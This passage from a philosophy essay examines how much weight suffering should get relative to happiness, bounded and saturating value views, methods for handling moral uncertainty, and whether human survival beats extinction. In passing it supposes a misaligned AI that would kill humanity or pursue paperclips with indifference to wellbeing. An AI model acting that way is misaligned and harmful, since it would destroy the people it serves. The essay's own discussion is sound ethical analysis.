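The methods agree about the small civilisation but not about the large ones. In a huge good future, the value of happiness is close to its ceiling, so the last 99% of the happiness adds very little. The suffering is a small share of the total but a large amount, and it counts at or near its full rate. If badness is unlimited, any future with more than 100 units of suffering is worse than extinction, no matter how happy everyone else is.

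Moorhouse and MacAskill give a more extreme example, in which both goodness and badness have limits and a common-sense utopia gets more than halfway to the limit on goodness. If a civilisation covers 10²² stars and uses one part in 10²² of its resources for bad things, it uses a star system's worth of resources for them. That is enough to remove more than half of the future's possible value. The same fraction of today's global wealth, which they put at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent.

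Subtracting first avoids this but implies that a very small change can matter a great deal, which is hard to believe. A civilisation with a million units of happiness and a million of suffering scores zero, and adding 100 units of happiness raises its score to 50, half of the maximum. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe the same effect with millions of galaxies of good and bad things in exact balance, where adding a common-sense utopia around one star turns the whole into a mostly great future.

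They find it more natural to value happiness and suffering separately, and they reject any meaningful limit on badness. With such a limit, a little more happiness could justify adding a vast amount of suffering to a world already full of it. They therefore think the least implausible bounded view is perhaps one that limits how good happiness can be but not how bad suffering can be. On that view, however, R grows without limit, and even a tiny proportion of suffering can make a huge future bad overall. A modeller who adopts a ceiling to avoid extreme conclusions may therefore reach different extreme conclusions.

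### The Saturation View

MacAskill and the philosopher Christian Tarsney have since developed a bounded view with a different rationale. Forethought's draft *The Saturation View* (2026) starts from the worry that most theories recommend a monoculture. If one kind of life produces the most wellbeing per unit of resources, these theories imply that the best future consists almost entirely of copies of it. MacAskill thinks a world of very varied, excellent lives would be better, even if each life in the monoculture were slightly happier.

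The proposal treats possible experiences as points in a landscape, with similar experiences close together. Each happy experience lights up its own point and the area around it in proportion to how good it is. Each area has a maximum brightness, so near-copies add less and less once there are enough of them. The value of a world is the total brightness from happy experiences minus a separate total for unhappy ones.

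A toy version of the theory has nine cells, each worth at most 1. Copies of a single experience can add value to at most six cells, so a world containing only those copies is worth less than 6, while a varied world can approach 9. In the full theory, one kind of experience reaches only a tiny part of the landscape.

Value then has a ceiling because there are only so many kinds of good experience. The ceiling also limits the influence of unlikely outcomes, since an event with probability p can't change the expected value by more than p times the distance between the best and worst possible values. MacAskill wants the brightness to rise almost linearly until there are huge numbers of similar experiences, so a second copy of a blissful life would add nearly as much as the first. For ordinary choices, the results would then be much the same as those from adding up wellbeing.

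The draft considers three ways to treat suffering, with very different implications for R:

- Suffering adds up linearly, without any limit. R then grows with the size of the bad future.
- Suffering saturates in the same way as happiness, with an equal limit. This is the draft's default. R can't exceed 1 if the good future is close to the ceiling.
- Suffering saturates, but its limit is larger. R can then rise as far as the ratio of the two limits.

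MacAskill's main objection to the view that the badness of suffering has no upper limit is that it brings back the problem of tiny probabilities. That view would imply that a guaranteed billion galaxies of suffering is better than a billion billion galaxies of bliss plus an unimaginably small chance of some vast number of lives just barely not worth living.

If the badness of suffering approaches a limit, however, a small good can outweigh a great deal of further suffering. In a world that already contains enough torture of a certain kind, adding any amount of similar torture along with one life barely worth living could count as an improvement. Making the limit astronomically large would confine this problem to very unusual worlds but wouldn't remove it. MacAskill thinks any view that limits badness and ranks prospects by expected value will have a similar problem, and he considers his proposal's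 treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against it.

The default also limits how bad dolorium can be if it consists of identical tormented minds. In the toy version, such a future can't be worse than −6, so compared with a varied good future worth nearly 9, R is at most about 0.67. In the full theory, each kind of experience covers only a tiny area, so R could be minute even if the torment filled the universe.

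Few people would think torment matters so much less because the victims are alike. MacAskill has only a weak intuition that varied tortures are worse than the same torture repeated. In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, he suggests a variant with many types of happy experience but only one type of suffering. On that variant, whether the tormented minds are identical makes no difference, so R for a dolorium future could be far higher.

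### Does R depend on what exists elsewhere in the universe?

If a ceiling applies to the whole universe, the value of happiness on Earth depends on how much happiness there is everywhere else. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that anyone who refuses to bet on tiny chances of vast value has to let remote events, including those in ancient Egypt, affect how they rank prospects today.

The effect on R can be huge. Suppose distant aliens already enjoy a million units of happiness, and humanity's future will add either 10 units of happiness or 10 of suffering. If happiness and suffering are valued separately, with a ceiling of 100 on goodness and no limit on badness, the extra happiness is worth only about 0.0000001, while the suffering counts for 10. R is then about 100 million, compared with 1.1 if there are no aliens. If suffering is instead subtracted from happiness before f is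 applied, R is about 1, because f is almost straight over such a small change. For this reason, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect most views that limit the value of the whole universe to be close to linear in practice.

Tarsney and Thomas (2022), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove a related result for "variable value" views, which multiply average wellbeing by a function of population size that has a ceiling. When the background population (everyone our choices don't affect) is large enough, these views rank outcomes as if each extra life counted for its wellbeing minus the background average. Suppose the good and bad futures have equal populations, with everyone at +10 in the first and −10 in the second. If the background average is 2, each good life counts for 8 and each bad life for −12, so R is 1.5. If the average is −2, they count for 12 and −8, and R is 0.67. An estimate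 of R would therefore depend on the wellbeing of aliens and long-dead animals.

One way out is to limit only the difference that humanity makes, but this can favour an option that is worse for the universe on any reasonable view of risk. Suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to be worth 0 or 200. Option A adds 100 either way, giving totals of 100 or 300. Option B adds 310 if the rest is worth 0 and subtracts 95 if it is worth 200, giving totals of 310 or 105. Each option's two totals are equally likely, and B's are higher, at 105 instead of 100 and 310 instead of 300. But applying the invented formula to the difference humanity makes, with the same limit on gains and losses, gives A a score of 50 and B a score of about 13.

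The Saturation View makes the dependence on what exists elsewhere less troubling, because an experience affects the value of other experiences only if they are similar. Aliens with very different minds would not change the value of human lives. MacAskill adds that if trillions of exact copies of an ancient Egyptian society had already existed, it would seem natural to prefer creating something new.

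In an infinite and sufficiently varied universe, though, every possible kind of experience may already exist infinitely many times. On this view, nothing humanity did could then make the universe better or worse. MacAskill accepts that we may well live in such a universe. He leans towards letting extra experiences add infinitesimal amounts of value, which would break ties between worlds whose ordinary scores are equal.

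## Which number should someone use who is unsure which ethical view is right?

Few people who take all these arguments seriously will be certain of one moral weight. Suppose a modeller's spreadsheet has only one cell for w, but she is unsure what value to enter. She has a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) of 0.6 that w is 1, meaning that suffering counts the same as equal happiness, 0.3 that w is 10, and 0.1 that it is 1,000.

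A popular rule treats doubt about ethics like doubt about facts. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend a version called maximising expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option. Someone following this rule multiplies an option's choiceworthiness on each ethical view by their credence in that view, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. Someone who doubts that animals matter may still have good reason to order the vegetarian dish, because eating meat could be a grave wrong if animals do matter, while skipping it would be only a small loss if they don't.

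MacAskill and colleagues apply the same reasoning to suffering. Relieving suffering matters more than promoting happiness on some plausible views and equally on others, but it doesn't matter less on any reasonable view. Anyone who is unsure which view is right should therefore give suffering some extra weight. This puts the modeller's w above 1 but doesn't determine how far above.

### Two averages from one set of credences

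Suppose first that a unit of happiness is worth 1 on all three views. The average badness of a unit of suffering is then

0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 103.6,

so w is 103.6. Now suppose instead that a unit of suffering is worth −1 on all three views. A unit of happiness is worth 1 on the first view, 0.1 on the second and 0.001 on the third, and the average is

0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.6301,

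so w is 1/0.6301, or about 1.6. Her credences are the same in both calculations, but the answers differ by a factor of 65.

Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, describes this problem for someone evenly split between weights of 1 and 10. Their average is 5.5 if the value of happiness is held fixed and about 1.8 if the badness of suffering is. He thinks that holding the badness of suffering fixed unfairly favours the equal-weight view. With half of someone's credence on that view, the average stays below 2 however high the other weight is. The modeller's limit is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Holding happiness fixed has the opposite fault. If she raises the weight of 1,000 to a million, her average rises from 103.6 to about 100,000, though her credence in that view is still only 0.1.

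Anyone who averages values of R across ethical views has already chosen one of these methods, perhaps without noticing, because the scale gives the good future a value of 1 on every view. This amounts to holding the value of happiness fixed.

The question is difficult because an ethical view may not come with a unit of value. Multiplying all its values by a thousand changes none of its rankings, as with one person's utilities. So you can't tell from the rankings whether someone with a w of 10 cares more about suffering than a classical utilitarian does, or cares less about happiness.

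MacAskill and colleagues find the same ambiguity in the claim that animal and human welfare matter equally. It could mean that animals matter far more than most people think, or that humans matter far less. They treat these as two theories and allow people to have some credence in each. If the modeller treats suffering the same way, with half her credence on each way of fixing the scale, her w is 64. If she puts only 1% on the version that holds happiness fixed, it is 3.2. In a note to an earlier paper, *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2019) finds it somewhat plausible that the version with higher stakes will mostly decide the result, but adds that relying on a very small credence in this way might be a kind of fanaticism.

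Tomasik is more pessimistic. His *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty*, published on Reducing Suffering, discusses the same reversal for small and large brains and argues that nothing can resolve it when the uncertainty is moral, because different theories' values have no common measure. Tarsney's *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* proposes comparing theories only when they share principles strong enough to provide a basis for comparison. The modeller's three views share two such principles, that happiness is good and that suffering is bad, but each principle supports a different average.

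Whether she should hold happiness or suffering fixed may depend on why she takes a high w seriously. If she read about torture and decided that it was much worse than she had thought, her opinion of happiness hasn't changed, so it makes sense to hold happiness fixed. If she was persuaded that pleasure is mostly relief from craving, as in the model Vinding describes, her opinion of happiness has changed, and it makes more sense to hold suffering fixed. She may have some credence in both arguments and need both versions.

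### Does the size of the future settle it?

In population ethics, the choice of theory is sometimes easier when many lives are at stake. Greaves and Ord show in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that as the number of lives grows, expected moral value increasingly favours the options that are best on the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, and on closely related views. This holds even for someone who has little credence in those views, because value grows more slowly or stops growing on the rival views the paper considers.

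This can make R much lower than the average of the views' separate ratios when one view is bounded, as in the previous section. Take a good future with 10 million units of happiness and a bad one with 10 million units of suffering, with w at 1. R is 1 on the linear view and 100,001 on the view that limits goodness to 100 but leaves badness unlimited, so the average ratio is about 50,000. The two views value the first few units of happiness almost identically, so that is a natural place to match their scales. The good future is then worth 10 million on one view and 100 on the other, and the bad future is worth −10 million on both. For someone evenly split between the views, the good future is worth about 5 million on average, so R is about 2.

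Rozendal points out that scale doesn't settle the disagreement about w in the same way. Value also grows without limit on a view with a w of 10, so neither that view nor the equal-weight view becomes negligible at large scales. He imagines a future with 10²¹ happy lives and half as many equally unhappy ones. This future is enormously good at a w of 1 and enormously bad at a w of 10, and making it larger makes it better on the first view and worse on the second. Every future with between one and ten times as much happiness as suffering falls in what he calls the disagreement zone. For the modeller, who takes a w of 1,000 seriously, the zone extends to futures with a thousand times as much happiness as suffering.

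### Giving each view an equal spread

Ted Lockhart proposed making the distance between the best and worst options the same on every theory, an idea MacAskill and colleagues discuss. Suppose the good future holds one unit of happiness and the bad future one unit of suffering. The distance between them is 1 + w, so the modeller divides each view's values by that amount. A unit of happiness is then worth 1/2, 1/11 and 1/1,001 on the three views, and a unit of suffering is worth −1/2, −10/11 and −1,000/1,001. Averaging these gives a w of about 2.1.

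However, this figure depends on what the futures contain. If the bad future holds only a hundredth of a unit of suffering, the same method gives a w of 14. A moral weight is supposed to be independent of the amount ratio, but a modeller who normalises by range has to recalculate w whenever she revises *a*.

MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, the average squared distance of the options' values from their mean. They argue that this gives every theory equal influence, whereas equalising the range gives too much influence to theories that put nearly all options at one extreme or the other. If the modeller weights the good future, extinction and the bad future equally, w is about 1.9. If half the outcomes are good futures, 0.1% are filled with suffering and the rest are extinction, w is 5.5. Rozendal thinks variance is elegant in theory but hard to apply to the long-term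 future, because nobody knows the full range of possible futures or how to weight them.

MacAskill and colleagues recommend equal variance only for theories that have no common scale. To argue against using it more widely, they compare two utilitarians, one who counts only humans and one who also counts each animal as half a human. A world of 100 humans and 800 animals naturally scores 100 for the first and 500 for the second. Making the two ranges equal would cut the value of the 100 humans to 20 for the person who counts animals. But someone who starts caring about animals thinks that more is at stake, not that people matter less. The same could be true of someone who comes to think that torture is worse than they had supposed.

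### Favourites, delegates and bargains

The modeller could avoid all these comparisons by following the view she finds most likely, which gives a w of 1. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe two problems with this approach. The first is that it ignores the stakes, so a credence of 51% in a view on which an option is slightly better outweighs a credence of 49% in one on which it is disastrous. The second is that the result depends on how finely she divides the views. If she splits her equal-weight view into three versions with a credence of 0.2 each, the most likely view becomes the one with a w of 10.

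Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, suggest imagining a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to your credence in it. The modeller's parliament might have 60 delegates for a w of 1, 30 for 10 and 10 for 1,000. Under majority rule the 60 would win every vote, so she would follow only the view she finds most likely. Newberry and Ord instead use proportional chances voting, where a motion backed by 10% of the delegates has a 10% chance of passing, so even a small group has some influence to trade.

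Greaves and Cotton-Barratt turn the idea of a negotiation into a formula, taken from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. For each option, the decision-maker calculates how much better it is on each view than a fallback, which represents a failure to agree. They raise each gain to the power of their credence in that view, multiply the results, and choose the option with the largest product. The method needs no common unit between views, because doubling all the values on one view multiplies every product by the same factor and doesn't change the choice.

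Suppose the modeller is dividing a fund between preventing extinction and preventing suffering-filled futures. Preventing extinction comes first at a w of 1, and preventing suffering-filled futures comes first at 10 and at 1,000. If the fallback is the worst division on each view, and a share x goes to preventing extinction, the formula maximises

x^0.6 × (1 − x)^0.4,

which is largest at x = 0.6. She should therefore divide the money 60 to 40. But suppose a third project achieves 70% of the possible gain on every view. The product is now largest when the whole fund goes to that project.

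Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, defend a bargaining approach partly because many people already split their donations in proportion to their credence in each ethical view. They also explain why a simple split can fail. A donor might be torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people. If she gives half her money to a fertility programme and half to a contraception programme, their effects cancel out. Bed nets against malaria aren't the best choice on either view, but they are better than nothing on both, so Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should spend all the money on bed nets.

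With the invented odds from the first section, the modeller's views conflict in this way over survival, which is good if w is 1 and very bad if w is 1,000. Making suffering-filled futures less likely is good at both values, so it is a natural compromise.

Bargaining has drawbacks too. The 60 to 40 division would be the same if the most extreme weight were a million instead of 1,000, which may be reassuring or may seem to ignore what is at stake. The choice of fallback affects the outcome, and it is unclear what would count as a failure to agree, because no actual people are negotiating. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively rated bargaining below one version of expected choiceworthiness in their draft, but in the published version (2024) they leave open which is better.

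| Method | The modeller's w |
|---|---|
| Hold the value of happiness fixed | 103.6 |
| Put half her credence on each way of fixing the scale | 64 |
| Equal variance, with 0.1% of outcomes suffering-filled | 5.5 |
| Equal range | 2.1 |
| Equal variance, with three outcomes counted equally | 1.9 |
| Hold the badness of suffering fixed | 1.6 |
| Follow the favourite view | 1 |
| Bargaining | None: the result is a division of the money |

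### When one of the views is lexical

The modeller might replace her w of 1,000 with a lexical view, on which no amount of happiness makes up for extreme suffering. If she holds happiness fixed, her average w then becomes infinite, even if her credence in the lexical view is one in a trillion.

She can't easily avoid this problem by lowering that credence to zero. MacAskill and colleagues point out that this would mean being certain that no argument or evidence could ever change her mind, and Mogensen's premises alone are plausible enough to make such certainty look rash. She can't simply accept the result either, because she should presumably also have a tiny credence in views on which the same option is infinitely good. The sum then contains both plus and minus infinity, so it is undefined.

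MacAskill and colleagues mainly reply that doubts about facts cause this problem too, since nobody can rule out an infinitely good heaven that only churchgoers enter. They expect the best solution for doubts about facts to work for ethics as well, though they don't think anyone has a wholly satisfactory one.

They also suggest treating absolutist theories as mere rankings, with no information about how much worse one option is than another. A voting method can then combine them with other theories without any infinite numbers. Another suggestion is to have some credence in a different way of matching the scales, using two-part scores whose first part takes priority. Suppose the modeller has a credence of 0.1 in the lexical view and 0.05 in a version of the equal-weight view that puts all happiness and suffering in the first part of the score. If the bad future's first part is −1 on both views,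 its average is −0.15, while the good future's is 0.05. R is then 3 rather than infinite.

However, R depends heavily on her credence in that version of the equal-weight view, and would be 101 if that credence were 0.001. The rest of her credence, 0.85 in the first case, would only break ties. Bargaining limits the lexical view's influence more directly, because that view's share depends on her credence in it. But the model used by Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assumes that every theory satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, and lexical views violate one of them, continuity.

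### MacAskill's estimate

MacAskill tries to answer the modeller's question by estimating that bads deserve 4 to 10 times the weight of goods. He gives this estimate in a footnote to his 2025 essays, without stating his credences or explaining how he compares values between theories. He doesn't appear to have since published the draft work behind it.

Without that information it is hard to know how robust the estimate is. The modeller's credences can give a result between 4 and 10, but only with certain assumptions. If she divides her credence between the two ways of fixing the scale, she needs to put between about 1.5% and 5.4% on holding happiness fixed. If she puts 50% on it, she gets 64. People with different credences could reach 4 to 10 in other ways.

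The figure is for w, not R, and it doesn't include how common suffering will be. MacAskill separately lists his expectation that people will create bads less often than they miss chances to create goods. On the invented odds, the break-even R is 10.9. A w of 10 therefore makes survival worse than extinction only if the bad future holds more than 1.09 times as much suffering as the good one holds happiness. With a w of 4, the bad future would have to hold more than 2.7 times as much.

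### Could the expected value be undefined?

Even someone certain about w might not be able to calculate the value of survival. In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson argues that the expected value of the future may not exist for people who value lives equally whenever they occur, add up that value, and rank options by expected value.

His first example is the Pasadena game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the payoff is 2ⁿ/n, as a gain when n is odd and a loss when n is even. The chance of each result is 1/2ⁿ, so the expected value should be

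1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

The terms add up to about 0.69 in that order. Taking one gain and then two losses each time gives about 0.35, and other orders can give any total. The game has no expected value because nothing about it makes one order correct. The total depends on the order because the gains alone add up to infinity, and so do the losses, even though each payoff is finite.

Wilkinson gives two arguments that the real future is like this. The first is that somebody might play such a game some day, and any chance of that would make the whole calculation undefined. He doesn't find this conclusive, because we may know that nobody ever will. The second concerns a future so distant that we can predict almost nothing about it from present evidence. Humanity has some chance of surviving until then, and Wilkinson argues that a reasonable model of what follows, in which separate clusters of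 life reproduce themselves, gives a similarly badly behaved distribution. He calls the model very speculative.

If Wilkinson is right, expected value theory alone never ranks one real option above another. A person could respond by becoming sensitive to risk, but Wilkinson thinks a strong enough extension of expected value theory might solve the problem without risk sensitivity. Limits on both goodness and badness would also guarantee a defined expected value, but they would bring the oddities described in the previous section.

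This argument doesn't apply to R, because R compares two particular futures and doesn't require a sum over all of them. A model with a short list of possible futures also gives a definite answer. But that answer may depend on where the list stops, so the modeller should check whether adding a few larger and less likely futures, good and bad, changes it.

### Ways to report R

Readers can't see all these choices in a single value of R. The table shows what the modeller could publish instead. It uses the invented odds, which make survival worth 0.545 − 0.05R, and assumes that the bad future contains as much suffering as the good one contains happiness (*a* = 1).

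| Moral weight | Her credence | R | Value of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.495 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 10 | 0.045 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 | −49.455 |

Readers can use the row closest to their own view and ignore her credences. Averaging the last column needs care because it holds the value of happiness fixed across theories. That average is −4.6, which makes survival far worse than extinction. If she holds the badness of suffering fixed instead, survival is worth about 0.47 of a good future. The choice of how to compare values between theories can therefore change even the sign of the result.

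She could more briefly report a range for R, either 1.6 to 104, which covers both ways of averaging, or a wider one that also allows for doubt about *a*. She should say which kinds of uncertainty the range includes. She should also test values that increase by a constant factor, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, because nearly all evenly spaced values between 1 and 1,000 would be above the point where the answer changes.

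The break-even value is the most useful figure for readers who disagree with her. She can write that survival is better than extinction if R is below 10.9, and that she puts 90% of her credence on views that set R below that. The 10.9 depends on her odds for each future but not on any ethical credences, so someone with a different view of suffering can compare it with their own R. For readers with a lexical view, who have no finite R, she can add how much extreme suffering she expects if humanity survives and how much if it doesn't.

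## How likely are good and bad futures, and what would follow extinction?

The break-even R of 10.9 depends on an invented 5% chance of a suffering-filled future. If that chance were 10%, with the extra 5 percentage points taken from the flawed future, the break-even would fall to 5.4, and someone with an R of 10 should no longer be glad if humanity survives. R can't settle the question without probabilities for each future, and there are no statistics from which to get them.

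Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), argue that reducing the risk of extinction does good on most views that judge actions by their consequences. DiGiovanni replied in *A longtermist critique* (2021). Their disagreement is mainly about futures in which humanity's descendants settle space, because those futures would contain nearly everyone who ever lives.

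Brauner and Grosse-Holz begin by imagining that humanity spreads through space more or less as it is now, with its animals. Most people seem glad to be alive, but 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms, and most small wild animals die painful deaths soon after birth. In their model, total welfare is positive if each animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and negative if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. (With the square root, a creature with a millionth of a human's neurons counts a thousandth as much as a human instead of a millionth.) The projection isn't much use when its sign changes so easily, and they rely more on an argument about what powerful agents will want.

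### The argument from intention

Future agents might want what we would want after long reflection (parallel preferences), exactly what we find bad (anti-parallel preferences), or things we find neutral (orthogonal preferences). An AI that only wanted to make paperclips would have orthogonal preferences, because it would be indifferent to happiness.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect a mixture of parallel and orthogonal preferences, because very few of the countless things an agent could want are the exact opposite of what we value. They claim that the good futures will contain more value than the bad ones contain disvalue, since agents in the good ones will deliberately use resources to create value, while agents in most of the bad ones will be indifferent. They don't claim that most futures will be good.

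MacAskill makes a similar argument. He claims that people rarely pursue bad things for their own sake, and thinks this makes near-best futures so much more likely than near-worst ones that the future is good on balance.

The difference in likelihood has to be larger than R to support that conclusion. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that future agents will spend 40 times as many resources on aims parallel to ours as on aims opposed to them. If the same resources can produce equal amounts of happiness and suffering, the deliberate happiness outweighs the deliberate suffering for anyone who gives suffering less than 40 times the weight of happiness. DiGiovanni thinks the ratio of resources is 10 at most. MacAskill's own weights of 4 to 10 are far below 40 but only just within DiGiovanni's limit.

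Comparing the two extremes also leaves out the futures in between. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves describe a great future as a narrow target and warn of moral catastrophe even in a future of abundance. If near-best and near-worst futures are both rare, whether the total is positive or negative could depend on ordinary flawed futures, where most of the suffering would not be anyone's goal.

### Suffering without bad intentions

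Factory farming is the obvious example of suffering as a side effect. Farmers and shoppers want cheap meat, and hardly any of them want animals to suffer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that side effects like this could outweigh the intended benefits. But they think even a little concern for digital workers would greatly reduce such suffering, because a civilisation could probably prevent most of it and keep most of the workers' output.

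The same has arguably been true of farm animals for decades, and worldwide meat consumption per person has risen for more than fifty years. DiGiovanni notes that someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to prevent any large increase in human-caused suffering would have been profoundly wrong. Digital minds may be even harder to sympathise with than chickens, and Mogensen notes that humanity's treatment of animals may be a bad sign for artificial minds that people regard mainly as tools.

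In the earlier example of a miserable digital workforce, hedonium on 0.01% of the energy made up for all the workers' suffering at a weight of 10. Neglect therefore weakens the argument from intention most where almost nobody creates happiness for its own sake, or where the work requires intense suffering. A civilisation of indifferent agents could easily meet the first condition, so the argument depends on at least a few agents being actively benevolent, not just on an absence of cruel ones.

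Threats are a different problem, because someone can create suffering deliberately without valuing it. *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (Anthis 2022) gives the example of an agent who threatens to torture simulated copies of a rival unless the rival hands over resources. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect such conflicts to use few resources, since they leave everyone worse off. Anthis points out that a threat may work without being carried out, and that agents could commit in advance to ignoring threats. DiGiovanni is less confident, because game theory offers several reasons why rational agents might fail to reach deals that would benefit them all.

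A threat to create suffering works best against someone who cares about suffering, so the spread of compassion could make such threats more tempting even as it makes near-best futures more likely.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think most societies would restrain plain cruelty. If 5% of people want to hurt some group and 95% object, there will probably be laws against it, and fewer than 5% will do it. The argument is convincing for a society with one set of laws, but much less so for a dictator who never dies or for settlements many light years apart. With a 50% chance of the good future and an R of 10, the chance of a future ruled by such a dictator has to stay below about 5% for the expected good to outweigh the expected harm.

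### Which objections need extra weight on suffering?

DiGiovanni accepts that reducing extinction risk is probably good by the standards of someone who values only happiness and gives suffering little extra weight. He therefore addresses several of his objections to people with other values, but some apply whatever weight a person gives to suffering.

| Step in the case for survival | DiGiovanni's objection | Does it need extra weight on suffering? |
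|---|---|---|
| Happy lives can make up for miserable ones | Enough lives barely worth living could then make up for any amount of torment | Yes, and no finite weight is enough |
| Future people will reflect and share our considered values | Lasting civilisations will tend to favour existence and growth, even at the cost of more suffering | Mostly |
| Factory farming will probably end | New victims, such as digital minds, may replace the animals | No |
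| Agents will deliberately create more value than disvalue | Value may be complex and hard to create, while suffering is simple | No, but it needs a complex view of value |
| Other civilisations would be worse than ours | They would have to be much worse, because they may never appear | Yes, or some other reason to think human expansion bad |
| Humans could relieve suffering elsewhere | They might well add more than they relieve | Yes |
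| Preventing extinction also prevents smaller catastrophes | Other projects may do this more directly | No |

The objection in the first row uses the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which compares two worlds. The first contains only blissful lives, with no suffering. The second contains an even larger number of people in torment, plus a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. If happiness and suffering add up, the second world is better once the vast population is large enough. Giving suffering a weight of 100 only means that this population has to be 100 times as large. Anyone who can't accept this has a reason to consider a lexical view, despite the problems described earlier, but not a reason to expect the future to contain more suffering than happiness.

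The objection about complexity can change the answer even for someone with a w of 1. Suppose a future is good only if it has happiness, freedom, knowledge and friendship, and each has an independent 50% chance. The chance of all four is about 6%. If there is a 5% chance of a suffering-filled future and every other future is worth nothing, the break-even R is 1.25, compared with 10 for someone who cares only about happiness.

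Assuming that these goods are independent is probably too pessimistic, since a civilisation that secures freedom may well secure knowledge and friendship too. A future with only three of the four goods would presumably also be worth something. But people who believe that value is fragile should check whether their optimism is based on the probability of a merely happy future.

DiGiovanni recommends improving the futures in which humanity survives. He doesn't conclude that anyone should make extinction more likely, because trying to do so would discredit the cause of reducing suffering, betray people with other values, and risk catastrophes that leave survivors in a worse world.

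### Arguments on both sides

Anthis collected a much longer list of arguments about whether human expansion into space would be good. Many of them come in pairs, one hopeful and one worrying, based on the same feature of the world.

| Topic | Reason for hope | Reason for worry |
|---|---|---|
| History | Violence, disease and poverty have declined | Humans have harmed other humans and animals on a huge scale |
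| Intention | People seem to want good more than bad | Desires for power, status and novelty often harm others |
| Evolution | It can favour altruists who care about later generations | It seems to produce more suffering than happiness in wild animals |
| Power | Beings that can suffer may be able to leave bad situations | Others may create and control most of the beings that can suffer |
| Cooperation | Agents gain by working together | Weak minds have nothing to trade, and strong agents can make threats |

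Most of the progress in the first row benefited humans, who may be a tiny minority of future minds. Even for humans, the evidence on happiness is mixed. In a large American survey, for example, happiness hardly changed between 1972 and the pandemic. Anthis also mentions that future people may discover moral truths and act on them, though he doubts such truths exist.

Anthis scored each argument and combined the scores in several ways. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. These percentages describe how the answer varies with the method and with whose scores he used, rather than the probabilities of good and bad futures, so they don't belong in the formula for survival. The arguments also overlap, and he warns against counting the same evidence twice.

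### Estimates people have stated

In an old online exchange, Tomasik agreed that the future plausibly holds 2 to 50 times as much expected happiness as expected suffering, if one weighs the two as ordinary people do. He considers those weights "insane", and using his own, the expected value of the future is almost certainly negative.

The range is for an E-ratio that already includes the weight ordinary people give to suffering. For someone who gives suffering ten times that weight, the range becomes 0.2 to 5, so the future could be net negative or net positive. The rates at which ordinary people trade suffering for happiness may also be less symmetrical than they sound. Tomasik's example is accepting a minute of medieval torture in return for a few days or weeks of good life. A week has about 10,000 minutes, so someone who would accept the torture only for at least a week of good life gives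 a minute of torture at least 10,000 times the weight of a minute of good life.

In 2022, Pilz, Bergman and colleagues took part in a competition that assigned them to argue against Brauner and Grosse-Holz's conclusion. Afterwards, members of the team still thought that reducing extinction risk was at least 50% likely to be good overall. One put the likelihood at 85%, and another put it at 95% for reducing extinction risks from AI and 75% for reducing those from other causes.

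Aaron Bergman gave a 30% chance that pressing a button to reduce extinction risk, and change nothing else, would do good, but a 75% chance that the work people actually do to reduce that risk does good. Most of the 75% came from work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), which he thinks also reduces the risk of astronomical suffering.

Other work to prevent extinction has useful side effects too. Rozendal argues that reducing the causes of extinction could be good even if the future is worse than extinction, because the same causes can produce smaller catastrophes that leave survivors on a worse path. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate the long-term benefit of preventing those catastrophes at half the benefit of preventing extinction. They exclude misaligned AI, which they think is more likely to kill everyone than to leave survivors.

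More recent statements are no more precise. In a *Discussion Thread* for a 2025 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant judged the value of a surviving civilisation to be positive, "but not robustly so". None of these numbers comes from a method with a track record. They are useful mainly for showing that informed people disagree about whether that value is positive or negative, and that some of this disagreement would remain if they all had the same R, because they also disagree about probabilities.

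### After humans

So far extinction has counted as 0, whatever follows it. An empty universe could count as 0 instead, with the good future still worth 1 and the bad one −R. The value of extinction would then depend on what it leaves behind, and preventing it would be worth the value of survival minus the value of extinction.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider three possible successors: another intelligent species that evolves on Earth, aliens, and an AI that destroyed humanity. They argue that we should prefer our own descendants to any of these, because the values we would reach on reflection probably depend partly on human culture and brains.

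This argument matters most for pessimists. If someone thinks human expansion would be bad and expects other civilisations to be worse, extinction no longer looks like a way to avoid a bad future. An optimist's estimate of the value of preventing extinction could rise, because a successor might be terrible, or fall, because it might be only a little less good than humanity.

The next table uses the invented odds for human survival and assumes a 20% chance that another civilisation would follow extinction. In the last three rows, that civilisation has a 50% chance of the good future and the chance shown of the bad one. Otherwise, its future is flawed.

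| What may follow extinction | Value of extinction | Gain from preventing it | Break-even R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.545 − 0.05R | 10.9 |
| A civilisation with a 5% chance of the bad future | 0.109 − 0.01R | 0.436 − 0.04R | 10.9 |
| A civilisation with a 10% chance of it | 0.108 − 0.02R | 0.437 − 0.03R | 14.6 |
| A civilisation with a 30% chance of it | 0.104 − 0.06R | 0.441 + 0.01R | None: survival is better at any R |

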